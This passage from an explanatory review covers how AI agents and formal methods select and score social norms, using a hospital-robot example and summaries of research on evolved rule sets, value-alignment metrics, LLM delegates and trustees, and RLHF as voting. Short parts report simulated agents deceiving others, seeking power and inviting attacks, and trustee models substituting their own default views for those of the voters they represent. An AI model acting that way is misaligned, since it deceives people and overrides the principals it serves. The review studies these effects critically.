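A designer could skip the agents' votes and search for the rules that produce the best result. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) did this with an evolutionary search like the one in the earlier tax simulation, except that it altered sentences instead of numbers. A language model revised a list of rules, six agents played a game under the new list, and the program favoured the lists that scored best. The program evolved three collections of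 lists in parallel for up to 30 iterations and regularly exchanged the best lists between them.

In the game, two teams gather materials for separate building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so at most two of the six can survive. The score is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C).

P is the share of projects completed, V is the share of agents still alive, and C measures attacks and thefts. Each ranges from 0 to 1. Because four agents always die, the highest possible score is 0.6.

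| Rules | Projects completed | Agents alive | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The search produced seven rules in order of priority. The first requires agents to immediately deposit any material their team needs. Under "be helpful, harmless and honest", agents spent 62% of their actions on messages and other social actions, and some announced their plans while still carrying wood they could have deposited. Under the evolved rules, that share fell to 0.9%. When all agents follow the same precise rules, they can predict one another without much discussion.

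The comparison with Claude is less impressive than it looks. Kumar, Saito and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the instructions they print describe the game without mentioning the score, while the search received the score after every attempt. The search also developed and tested its rules in the same small game, so the rules might not work elsewhere.

This approach avoids the bottleneck that Rehm found, since no agent has to approve a rule that may make it lose its place. But the outcome depends entirely on the researchers' formula. One evolved rule is to avoid attacks because "minimizing conflict protects score". The three sets of rules that avoided mass violence all left the same share of agents alive, so most of the improvement came from faster building. Neither the agents nor the search could reject the eliminations themselves. If a search used Rehm's measure of survival,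 it might well select a rule that expels four agents in the first round, because exile doesn't lower the score and one agent is easy to feed.

### Agents with something to lose

The agents in these experiments lose nothing outside the game. After a fishing group exiles a member, the same model can play that member again in the next run. Any concern they show for their survival comes from their training and instructions. Under fatal scarcity, they accepted their own removal 2.5% of the time when given the note about self-interest and 91% when given the note about sacrifice. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how robots would vote under a hospital's instructions.

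In the hospital, the people who depend on the robots would bear most of the consequences of the robots' votes. If the robots voted to withdraw the maternity robot, the ward would stop getting its deliveries and its patients would wait longer. An agent that volunteers for exile may look admirable in the fishery, but a maternity robot that did the same would be giving up a service that belongs to the ward. In these simulations, no agent acted on behalf of people who could lose something through its vote.

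The procedural failures depend less on what the agents stand to lose. A preview that lists only immediate effects will omit a deferred removal whether the voters are fishing agents or hospital robots, and an "implemented" label can be wrong in either setting. A game gives weaker evidence of how faithfully an agent votes on someone else's behalf. A more direct test would give each agent a principal with real money or time at stake, show both the same ballot, and count how often their votes differ.

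## How can a norm be scored against a human value?

To tell whether an accepted norm protects privacy or reduces inequality, someone has to define what privacy or equality means in the agents' world and then work out how the norm affects it.

### Values as preferences between states

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, express a value as numerical preferences between states of the world, an approach that *Measuring Value Alignment* later adopted. A norm is aligned with a value to the degree that enforcing the norm moves the world to states that the value ranks higher. The measure is

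Algn(n, v, α) = [Σₚ Σ_d Prf(p_I[d], p_F[d])] ÷ [Σₚ length(p)].

Here n is the norm, v is the value, and α is the person or agent whose preferences count. Each p is a path, meaning one sequence of states that could follow once the norm is in force, and length(p) is its number of steps. The states before and after step d are p_I[d] and p_F[d]. Prf is the preference score from −1 to 1, and it is positive when α prefers the later state with respect to v. The formula adds up these preferences over every step of every path and divides by the total number of steps, so it gives the average change per step. (*Measuring Value Alignment* states that a positive number favours the earlier state, but its own worked example follows the convention used here.)

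Suppose the hospital rates patients' privacy on a scale from −1 to 1 today and after each of the next two weeks, and uses the change in the rating as Prf. If robots record only in corridors (option B), the rating goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.6. The changes are +0.3 and +0.1, so B's alignment with privacy is their average, +0.2. If robots record everywhere (option A), the rating goes from 0.2 to 0.0 to −0.2, so A's alignment is −0.2. The relative alignment of B over A is the difference, 0.4.

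Each norm usually has many possible paths. If the camera switch is faulty, B might take privacy from 0.2 to 0.1 and back to 0.2. The formula gives this path the same weight as the first, so B's alignment falls to 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1. If the fault occurs only one time in ten, 0.18 would be a better estimate. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that real paths are not equally likely and suggest weighting them when the probabilities are known. They also suggest sampling random paths of a fixed length, because a large world has too many paths to list.

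The average step can hide a temporary drop in a value. If privacy under B fell from 0.2 to −0.3 in the first week and then rose to 0.6, the average step would still be +0.2, because the later rise offsets the fall. The score would not show the privacy lost by patients filmed in that first week. Sierra and colleagues suggest that a future version could take such fluctuations into account.

The measure also gives credit for improving a state but not for keeping it good. *Measuring Value Alignment* compares two norms for a self-driving car that starts in a safe state. "Always drive slow" scores 0 on safety because the car stays safe, while "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. Zero is the better score here, so a norm's score means little until we compare it with another norm's score from the same starting state.

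The formula uses one person's preferences about one value, but a hospital would have to combine many people's preferences about several values. Plain averages give the same result whether the hospital combines values or people first, but Sierra and colleagues point out that other methods may not. Suppose a new norm is worth +0.4 on safety and −0.2 on privacy to the pharmacy, and −0.2 on safety and +0.4 on privacy to maternity. If the hospital averages each department's two scores and then takes the lower average, the norm scores +0.1. If it first takes the lower score for each value and then averages those, the norm scores −0.2.

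### Four versions of equality

Somebody also has to turn the value into a formula. Sierra and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. They compare three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one-third, and a progressive tax that takes 3 points from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9.

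It then scores them under four interpretations of equality. The first measures only the gap between the players' totals. When one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random, this formula favoured the progressive tax every time. The last counts a player's own gains "regardless of equality", and under it, having no tax always ranked first or joint first. When both players chose at random, no formula favoured any of the norms, because the players ended up roughly equal anyway.

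The paper's third formula rises with the player's own gain and falls with the other player's, so it doesn't fit the paper's description of it as preferring personal gain only if equality does not fall. If both players have 10 points and one gains 9 while the other gains nothing, the gaining player's score for that step is about +0.24. If both gain 6, it is 0. An agent that used this formula would prefer the less equal result and still report that it was promoting equality.

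### Searching for the best taxes

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, used simulations to search for norms instead of only comparing a few. They modelled a tax society, which Riad and colleagues later adapted for their search over several values followed by a vote. In the original version, ten of the 200 agents always try to evade tax. Both versions have the same four norms: the tax rates, the shares returned to each group, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine.

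Montes and Sierra score only the final state of each path, so alignment is the expected score after ten rounds. They base the equality score on the Gini index, as Riad and colleagues later did. Their fairness score is twice the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group, minus 1, so it ranges from −1 if none do to +1 if all do.

The search is again evolutionary, but it maximises one score at a time. It keeps 100 candidate norm sets, scores each in 500 simulated runs, and carries the five best into the next generation unchanged. The search stops when a set scores above 0.9, when 50 generations pass without improvement, or after 500 generations.

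| Aim of the search | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares returned, poorest to richest group (%) | Evaders caught | Fine | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting state) | – | – | – | – | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
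| Equality × fairness | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Highest possible lower score | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The search for equality almost eliminated differences in wealth, but only about 36% of evaders ended up in the poorest group. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders became the richest agents. (Riad and colleagues' comparison gave this norm set a fairness score of 0 instead of −0.28.)

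The search for fairness put over 96% of evaders in the poorest group. It did this mainly by taxing the two richest groups, where undetected evaders collect, at about 70% and giving the poorest group only 2% of the money, rather than by catching more evaders or fining them more heavily. The poorest group has 40 members, of whom at most 10 are evaders, so at least 30 honest agents also get the small share meant to keep evaders poor. The fairness score does not account for them.

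### Which norm deserves the credit?

A norm set can score well even if some of its norms contribute nothing. To divide the credit, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, which game theorists developed to share a group's earnings among its members. The method adds the norms one at a time in every possible order and averages each norm's effect:

φᵢ(v) = (1 ÷ |N|!) × Σ over all orders of [Algn with norm i added − Algn just before].

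Here φᵢ(v) is the credit norm i gets for value v, |N| is the number of norms, and |N|! is the number of orders in which they can be added.

Suppose the hospital's alignment with privacy is 0 with no norms, 0.3 with only a corridor rule, 0.1 with only a rule to delete footage daily, and 0.6 with both. The corridor rule adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The deletion rule adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to the total improvement of 0.6.

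| Norm | Credit for equality, in the set optimised for equality | Credit for fairness, in the set optimised for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shares returned | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Chance of catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Total improvement | 0.61 | 1.52 |

Tax rates account for nearly all of the effect on equality. The set of norms optimised for equality also includes a 61% fine, but the fine contributes almost nothing, so the search could probably have produced a very different figure. Without this analysis, a reader might conclude that equality requires heavy fines.

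A norm with a Shapley value of zero can still matter, because it may help in some combinations and do harm in others. In the set optimised for both values together, tax rates get 0.00, which surprised Montes and Sierra. They found that adding a norm could lower this set's score, so helpful and harmful effects may have cancelled out. The four printed Shapley values for this set add up to 0.83 instead of the expected 0.88, so the correct figure for tax rates may be slightly higher than the one printed.

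The credit a norm gets also depends on what would happen without it. In the tax society, removing a norm means setting taxes, detection and fines to zero, or returning equal shares to every group. With all four norms removed, nobody's wealth changes. Montes and Sierra say they have no general method for choosing such a baseline. The hospital has no obvious one, since robots without a camera rule must still either record or not. The corridor rule would get credit for privacy if the robots would otherwise record, and none if they would not.

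### Several values under one norm set

Montes and Sierra's other tool measures how well one norm set serves several values. Values are compatible to degree d under a norm set if its alignment with each of them is at least d, so the highest such d is the lowest alignment score. The same two values can look compatible or opposed depending on the norms. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.60 under the set optimised for fairness, but only −0.28 under the one optimised for equality.

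The last row of the main table shows the set of norms found by searching for the highest compatibility, 0.74. A hospital might reasonably prefer the set in the row above, which scores 0.03 lower on equality but 0.14 higher on fairness. Compatibility doesn't reflect this gain because it counts only the worst-served value. That is a sensible precaution when a low score means serious harm, but when both scores are already good, it means giving up a large gain on one value to avoid a small loss on the other.

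### Starting from a ranking of values

Simulation requires a model of the world, but decision-makers may have only a list of candidate norms and a view about which values matter most. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) use this information to rank sets of norms. The decision-makers rank the values and mark which values each norm promotes, without estimating by how much.

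Suppose the hospital ranks privacy above safety and has four candidate norms:

- Never record (promotes privacy).
- Record in corridors (promotes safety).
- Report collisions with footage (promotes safety).
- Give way to stretchers (promotes safety).

The method first ranks individual norms, placing the recording ban first and the three safety norms in a tie below it. When norms promote several values, it compares them by the highest-ranked value on which they differ. It then compares sets of norms by counting the norms at each level, starting from the top and moving down only if there is a tie. The set with the ban and the stretcher rule has one norm at each level, written (1, 1), and the set of three safety norms has (0, 3). The first set ranks higher because it has more norms at the top level.

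The winning set must also be consistent. Serramia and colleagues exclude sets that contain conflicting norms, interchangeable norms, or a general norm together with a special case of it. Here the ban conflicts with both norms that require recording, so the hospital can't adopt all four. If safety ranked above privacy, the three safety norms would win with (3, 0) against (1, 1).

A computer can give each norm a weight and look for the consistent set with the highest total, instead of ranking every possible set. Each safety norm gets 1 point and the ban gets 4, one more than all the lower norms combined. The sets score 5 and 3, in the same order as before. An earlier method from the same group gave the higher value a weight only slightly above the lower one. In the paper's example of airport border controls, that method chose three safety norms over free movement, even though free movement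 ranked first.

The 2020 method doesn't include costs, although the group's first work on norm selection, in 2017, considered the cost of putting norms into force. The hospital could add a budget as another constraint. If giving way to stretchers required sensors the hospital couldn't afford, the program would drop that norm and choose the ban alone, because the ban scores 4 points and the remaining safety norms score 2.

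This method is quick, and its reasons are easy to explain, but it can't reveal that a norm fails. If giving way to stretchers caused jams at the lifts, a simulation might show safety falling, while the ranking method would still count the norm as promoting safety. It also ranks a trivial privacy norm above any number of lifesaving safety norms. Serramia and colleagues chose not to ask how much each norm promotes a value because people find such figures hard to give and easily introduce errors and biases. That concern applies to simulation too, since its designers also have to choose numbers. Montes and Sierra object that the ranking method assumes the link between norms and values without justifying it.

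When several values rank equally, counting norms also lets somebody change the result by splitting one norm into two. One privacy norm loses to two safety norms, so splitting a corridor safety norm into one for the east corridor and one for the west could change the result. The method prevents this only if the general corridor norm is also on the list, because the two parts then count as redundant.

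### Proxies and simulated worlds

The fairness score in the tax society is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the value. Montes and Sierra argue that values are too abstract for a program to use directly, so a designer must turn each one into a concrete goal for a particular setting. Equality might mean a narrow spread of wealth in a tax system and an even split of chores at home. Defining goals this way makes the designer's choice visible and leaves people in control of what the value means. But a search will exploit whatever the proxy leaves out, such as what happens to honest agents in the poorest group.

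*Measuring Value Alignment* also notes that its formula does not account for changes in people's values or for the different degrees of confidence with which people may hold them. The paper has not tested its measure on real cases. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) argued that the field still had no foundational computational model of human values, and proposed one based on research in social psychology.

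Even a good proxy gives misleading results in an unrealistic simulation. The evaders in the tax society try to avoid tax in every round, however high the fine, so the simulation can't show whether fines deter anyone. The fine scored 0.42 for fairness by making evaders poorer. The honest agents also behave the same way throughout, even when a norm takes 72% of their wealth. Montes and Sierra kept the agents simple to focus on the search, and they expect the best norms to change if agents can decide whether to comply. Their percentages are therefore no guide to real taxes, but a hospital could use the same method with a simulation based on its own robots' records.

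### Duties and outcomes

Suppose a robot secretly films a patient, and the hospital deletes the footage before anyone sees it. If the privacy score depends on who watches the footage, the filming doesn't change the score, although most people would say the robot wronged the patient. The formal approach allows the hospital to include secret filming in its description of a state. But the score would then favour a norm that had robots secretly film one patient to prevent two other secret recordings, which a duty to each patient would forbid.

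Montes and Sierra hold that a norm's support for a value depends on the norm's outcomes, and argue that researchers must therefore test it. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, instead have the decision-maker judge actions directly. For each value, the decision-maker gives an action two ratings between −1 and 1, one for doing it and one for not doing it. An obligation's score is the first rating minus the second, divided by two. A prohibition's score is the negative of that, and a permission's score is a fraction of the obligation's.

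In one example, agents find rubbish in their way. For civility, cleaning it up rates 0.8 and leaving it rates 0, so an obligation to clean it up scores 0.4. For timeliness, cleaning it up rates −0.5 and leaving it rates 0.5, so the obligation scores −0.5. Civility has twice the weight of timeliness, so the obligation's total score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. Obliging agents to clean up all the rubbish they can see scores 0, and permitting them to kick it aside scores −1, so the method selects the obligation to clean up rubbish that is in their way.

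With this method, a hospital can rate secret filming as wrong even if nobody sees the footage. But the method adds up the scores, so a large enough benefit to safety could outweigh that wrong. Serramia and colleagues describe the method as inherently utilitarian. To make the duty not to film secretly absolute, the hospital would have to exclude any norm that permits secret filming before calculating the scores.

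### Who ranks the values?

The 2023 method assumes that a society's ranking of its values is already known, which its designers list as a limitation. To show where a ranking could come from, they use answers from the 2017 European Values Study, a survey of attitudes across Europe. The candidate norms permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and justified divorce. The two values are religion and permissiveness, weighted by the shares of respondents who did and did not call religion important in their lives.

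The method recommends permitting both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania. The Czech score for permitting adoption is only 0.07. Religious respondents there, 22% of the total, rated it −0.09 on average, while the other 78% rated it 0.12.

Multiplying each group's average by its share of respondents and adding the results gives the average answer of everyone surveyed, so these recommendations follow average opinion and the ranking of values makes no difference to them. The adoption score also came from a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, not whether the law should let them adopt. Serramia and colleagues present the case only as an illustration, but it shows how a method described as aligning norms with a society's values can let a majority's opinion decide what a minority may do. A hospital that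 surveyed all its staff about cameras would face the same problem if few of them worked in maternity and none were patients.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) aims to infer a society's values from preferences instead of assuming that someone knows them. Better inference would help, but somebody would still have to decide whose preferences to include.

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the agents do the scoring. A human designer would give each agent its own formula for a value. The agents would simulate the effects of proposed norms, then settle on a set of norms by voting, argument or negotiation. The paper leaves open where the values come from and accepts that the chosen norms may conflict with some agents' values. Agents may also define the same value differently. If the maternity robot measures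 privacy by how many patients appear in footage and the pharmacy robot by how many people watch it, they could vote for different camera rules even though both rank privacy first.

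## Do agents choose the norms that people would choose?

An agent's vote depends on whose values it follows, and the hospital could settle this in at least three ways. Each robot could be a delegate that votes as a particular person or department would. It could vote without such instructions, using the values its language model acquired in training. Or it could represent a moral view, so that one robot always votes for privacy and another for safety. Under each arrangement, the result can misrepresent people even if the votes are counted fairly.

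### Delegates

Most principals will never have given an opinion on a newly proposed norm, so a delegate has to predict it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested such predictions on 8,719 choices made by 267 volunteers in an online experiment. Each choice was between two policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as each person's age, sex, education and political orientation.

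The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted people's choices correctly 76.7% of the time, and three others were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat a rule that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's, so they had learned something beyond party loyalty. But they were not given any earlier choices by the people they were predicting, so two people with the same background would have had the same delegate.

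An agent that knows more about the person it represents should represent them better. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models sometimes caricatured groups of people and predicted majorities better than minorities. Predictions became more accurate and less biased when the models had more personal information.

In the Brazilian data, all six models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives or centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Such uneven accuracy can reverse a vote. Suppose 60 of 100 patients oppose corridor cameras and 40 support them. If delegates vote correctly for 65% of the opponents and 85% of the supporters, 21 opponents' delegates vote for the cameras and 6 supporters' delegates vote against them. The cameras win 55 to 45, although 73 of the 100 delegates vote correctly.

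*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared whole ballots. In an earlier experiment, 180 students in Zurich had voted on how to divide 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 city projects. The researchers gave the same task to 180 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 running on LLaMA-2, both now old. They measured the overlap between an agent's ballot and a student's by dividing the number of projects that appeared on both ballots by the number that appeared on at least one. Two five-project ballots that share two projects score 0.25, and random ballots would average about 0.13.

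GPT-4 agents scored 0.18 when told only that they were university students in Zurich, and 0.30 when also given a description based on their student's survey answers. Even with the description, they picked fewer than half of their student's five projects on average. The agents' collective ranking of the projects was closer to the students', with a correlation of 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1, because some individual errors cancel out.

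The agents also followed their descriptions too literally. Students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, while GPT-4 agents gave them a larger share. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students were also thinking of the wider community. A delegate that knows only its department's stated interests might similarly make the department look more selfish than it is. Reversing the order of the projects or their numbers also changed the collective result. Each agent gave a convincing explanation for its vote, so reading the explanations would not have revealed this problem.

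### Delegates that use their own judgment

Some people want a representative to do more than copy their opinions. In political theory, a trustee is a representative who follows his or her own view of what is best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared this role with that of a delegate, using 100 fictional American voters whose biographies GPT-4o had written. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be under each option and chose the better one.

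In one version, the trustee scored each option from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods and added up the scores:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅.

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much later periods count. If α is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

On contested policies, trustees that gave more weight to the long term moved towards the model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched this default 63% of the time as a delegate, when it was asked to imitate the voter, and 83% as a trustee, when it was asked to use judgment. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 57% and 72%. Average support for more immigration to the United States rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was especially large for Republican and low-income voters.

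On policies where experts broadly agree, trustees moved towards the expert view. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit of trustees, and it may be one. But every model's default already matched the experts on these policies, so the trustees may again have just reverted to those defaults. The voters were also invented, so nobody could say whether the trustees had served them well.

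A hospital that asks a robot to vote in a patient's "best interests" may therefore count the model's opinion as the patient's.

### Values acquired in training

The model's opinion also comes partly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give high scores to the answers people prefer, and the developer trains the language model to earn high scores. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this process makes a collective choice without treating it as one. Someone has to decide who compares the answers, by what criteria, and how to combine conflicting judgments.

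Developers have often used online job platforms to recruit the people whose judgments they combine. Conitzer and colleagues would instead choose a representative sample of everyone the system affects, or let everyone affected elect representatives. The rule for combining the judgments also matters, because different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings.

Standard reward learning already contains a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why it behaves like Borda. The usual method assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer y to answer z depends on the difference between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

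P(y preferred to z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[r(y) − r(z)]).

Training looks for the scores that best fit the comparisons. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the best-fitting scores satisfy this equation for each answer y:

average over z of (share of people who prefer y to z) = average over z of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[r(y) − r(z)]).

The left side is y's Borda score, which is how often people prefer y to a random alternative. The right side rises whenever r(y) rises, so an answer with a higher Borda score must get a higher learned score. Some developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, which changes the rule from Borda to Copeland.

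Borda favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may be reasonable, but adding near-copies of an answer can change the result, as the pharmacy's proposal to record everywhere and beep showed. In training, near-copies appear without anyone trying to rig the result, because a language model may express one opinion in a dozen slightly different ways. The learned scores can then depend on how often the model repeats itself. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers around them, but a designer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

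Reward models can also score an answer below one that everyone considers worse, which no standard voting rule would do. In practice, a reward model calculates all its scores from shared features of the answers, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that this can lead the model to give the unanimously preferred answer a lower score, because that fits the remaining comparisons better. Real people are rarely unanimous, but it would be hard to defend ignoring them when they are.

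Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose recording everywhere would benefit six employees by 1 point each and harm four patients by 5 each, for a total of −14. If it harmed the patients by only 1 point each, the total would be +2. In both cases, six people prefer recording and four do not. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can recover much of the missing information under certain conditions.

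Conitzer and colleagues propose making the collective choice explicit. For example, a jury could rank the answers, and a voting rule chosen in advance could combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them. People could then inspect and criticise the rule, but the hospital's patients would have a say only if someone included them in the jury.

### Agents that stand for a moral view

A hospital could avoid predicting individual opinions by having each robot represent a principle. Conitzer and colleagues discuss treating ethical principles as voters that rank the possible answers. In one design, people would explain their rankings by saying how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn how to score answers on each principle and how to combine the scores.

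This arrangement can protect people who can't express a preference. Conitzer and colleagues note that small children may need someone else to represent them, which applies to the newborns in the maternity ward. A robot that represents privacy could object to filming them even if no parent or nurse had thought to object.

But giving each principle an equal vote does not give people equal weight. Suppose one robot represents safety, one speed and one privacy. The safety robot votes to record everywhere to capture accidents, and the speed robot votes the same way to help the fleet avoid blocked corridors. Recording everywhere wins by two votes to one, even if nearly every patient cares more about privacy than about safety and speed combined. If the hospital splits privacy into confidentiality and dignity, each with its own vote, the result is a tie. Whoever writes the list of principles can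 therefore influence the result, much as someone could by copying voters.

People could first vote on the principles, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, but they would still have to agree on what each one implies.

### Repeating an experiment on justice

Researchers can compare the norms that people and agents choose by giving both the same decision. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, did this with a well-known experiment by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. The experiment tested the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society.

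Frohlich and Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five university students choose one of four principles for distributing income. An invented example shows how the principles differ. Suppose the possible societies are these:

| Society | Lowest income | Average income | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | $19,000 | $12,000 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $28,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $12,000 | $26,000 | $25,000 |
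| 4 | $11,000 | $21,000 | $15,000 |

Maximising the lowest income selects society 1, and maximising the average selects society 2. Maximising the average with a floor of $12,000 selects society 3. Maximising the average while limiting the gap to $15,000 selects society 4.

Each student first ranked the principles and learned how they worked. In four practice rounds, the student chose a principle, a random draw assigned an income class, and the experimenters paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then talked for at least five minutes, tried to agree unanimously on one principle, and confirmed any agreement by secret ballot. The group's choice affected larger payments, but the students did not know which income distributions would apply. If they failed to agree, a random draw determined their payments.

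Deck and colleagues repeated this experiment with 33 groups of agents running on three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The agents were told to behave like college students. They spoke in turn for up to ten rounds and privately assessed the situation before each turn. They could not propose new principles. Instead of money, they received changes to an imaginary bank balance.

The researchers then varied the models and the language of the agents' instructions. They tested Chinese models from the DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen families, as well as an open model from OpenAI and two versions of Grok, which are the other American models. For the language tests, they used Gemini again.

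| Principle agreed by the group | People | Gemini agents | Chinese models | Other American models | English | Mandarin | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lowest income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest average with a floor | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 | 30 | 27 | 17 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
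| None (the group failed to agree) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Total groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

People and Gemini agents favoured the same principle, the highest average with a floor. More groups of agents chose it (88%, compared with 68% of groups of people), and fewer failed to agree (9.1%, compared with 20.6%). Individual agents also moved closer to their group's choice than people did, which fits the conformity among agents in earlier experiments. Deck and colleagues describe the agents' choices as substantially more concentrated than people's, but with so few groups, a difference this large in support for the floor would arise by chance about 8% of the time, according to a standard exact test.

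The effects of model and language are less likely to be due to chance. Of the 33 groups running on Chinese models, 14 chose to maximise the lowest income, the principle closest to Rawls's own, compared with only one of the 34 human groups. Agents failed to agree in 15 Spanish-speaking groups and 4 English-speaking ones. A hospital could therefore change the norm its robots choose, or prevent them from choosing one, by changing its model supplier or translating a prompt.

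Support for the floor differed by eight groups between Gemini and the other American models, but by only six between those American models and the Chinese ones. Each category contains three models, which differ in much more than country of origin, so the table should not be read as a comparison between Chinese and American values. Deck and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained what caused the shifts and that results may change as developers replace the models.

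The agreement between people and Gemini is also weaker evidence than it looks because the original study is famous, so the models may have learned its result from their training data. The veil of ignorance also works differently for the agents. A student who voted for no floor risked going home with less money, whereas the agents had no place in society to be ignorant of. The table also shows only which principle each group chose, not how high it set the floor, so two groups in the same row could have agreed on very different protection for the poor.

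### How a mix of values changes a group

Agents' values affect what a group does as well as which principles it supports. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, created a simulated community of 25 agents running on GPT-4o. Every day, each agent could work at one of three factories, explore, send messages, give resources away or attack others. A factory's daily output was

R = C ÷ (1 + e^−0.3(n − 6)),

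where C is its maximum output and n is its number of workers, who shared the output equally. Agents started with 7 to 9 units of resources and used about one a day. Those that ran out left the simulation.

Together, the three factories could produce at most 25 units. They would produce only about 17 with the workers spread evenly, so the community began with a shortage.

The researchers used instructions to strengthen or weaken one value at a time from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. They measured the result as the average population over the run divided by the starting population. Weakening benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, while strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low. Changing conformity made almost no difference, and weakening tradition led to a brief boom before the population settled. Some agents also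 deceived others or sought power. One agent sent another a message inviting it to "join forces with me for a guaranteed attack".

The effects also depended on the proportion of agents with a changed value. The researchers tried 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and some effects appeared abruptly. The population changed sharply when about a quarter of the agents valued benevolence less, whereas valuing power more had its sharpest effect at about three-quarters. If something similar happens in a hospital, a software update that makes two of nine robots less considerate could affect the whole fleet, even though the other seven still pass every individual test.

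These results do not establish which values a hospital's robots should have. The agents did not vote on norms, and the experiment measured only how many survived. More agents survived when tradition was weakened, but that is not a reason for people to abandon their traditions. The shortage probably also made benevolence matter more than it would in a comfortable community. The experiment does support testing agents in the same mixture they will work in.

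### Does matching people make a norm right?

Even if a hospital's robots chose exactly the camera rule that a survey of patients supported, the rule might still be wrong. The survey measures what patients think, and a conclusion about what the hospital ought to do needs a further premise. Philosophers often call this the gap between "is" and "ought". Deck and colleagues raise a version of this objection against research that treats agreement with human opinion as proof of ethical adequacy. As the earlier example of adoption by homosexual couples shows, a norm can match average opinion and still treat a minority unjustly.

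A defender of matching can reply that the aim is legitimacy rather than moral truth. People who live under a norm have a claim to decide it, even if they might decide badly. A patient who loses a fair vote on corridor cameras has less reason to complain than one whose hospital adopted the same rule because a language model chose it. Conitzer and colleagues add practical reasons to consult a wide range of people, who are less likely to overlook something important and more likely to accept the resulting system.

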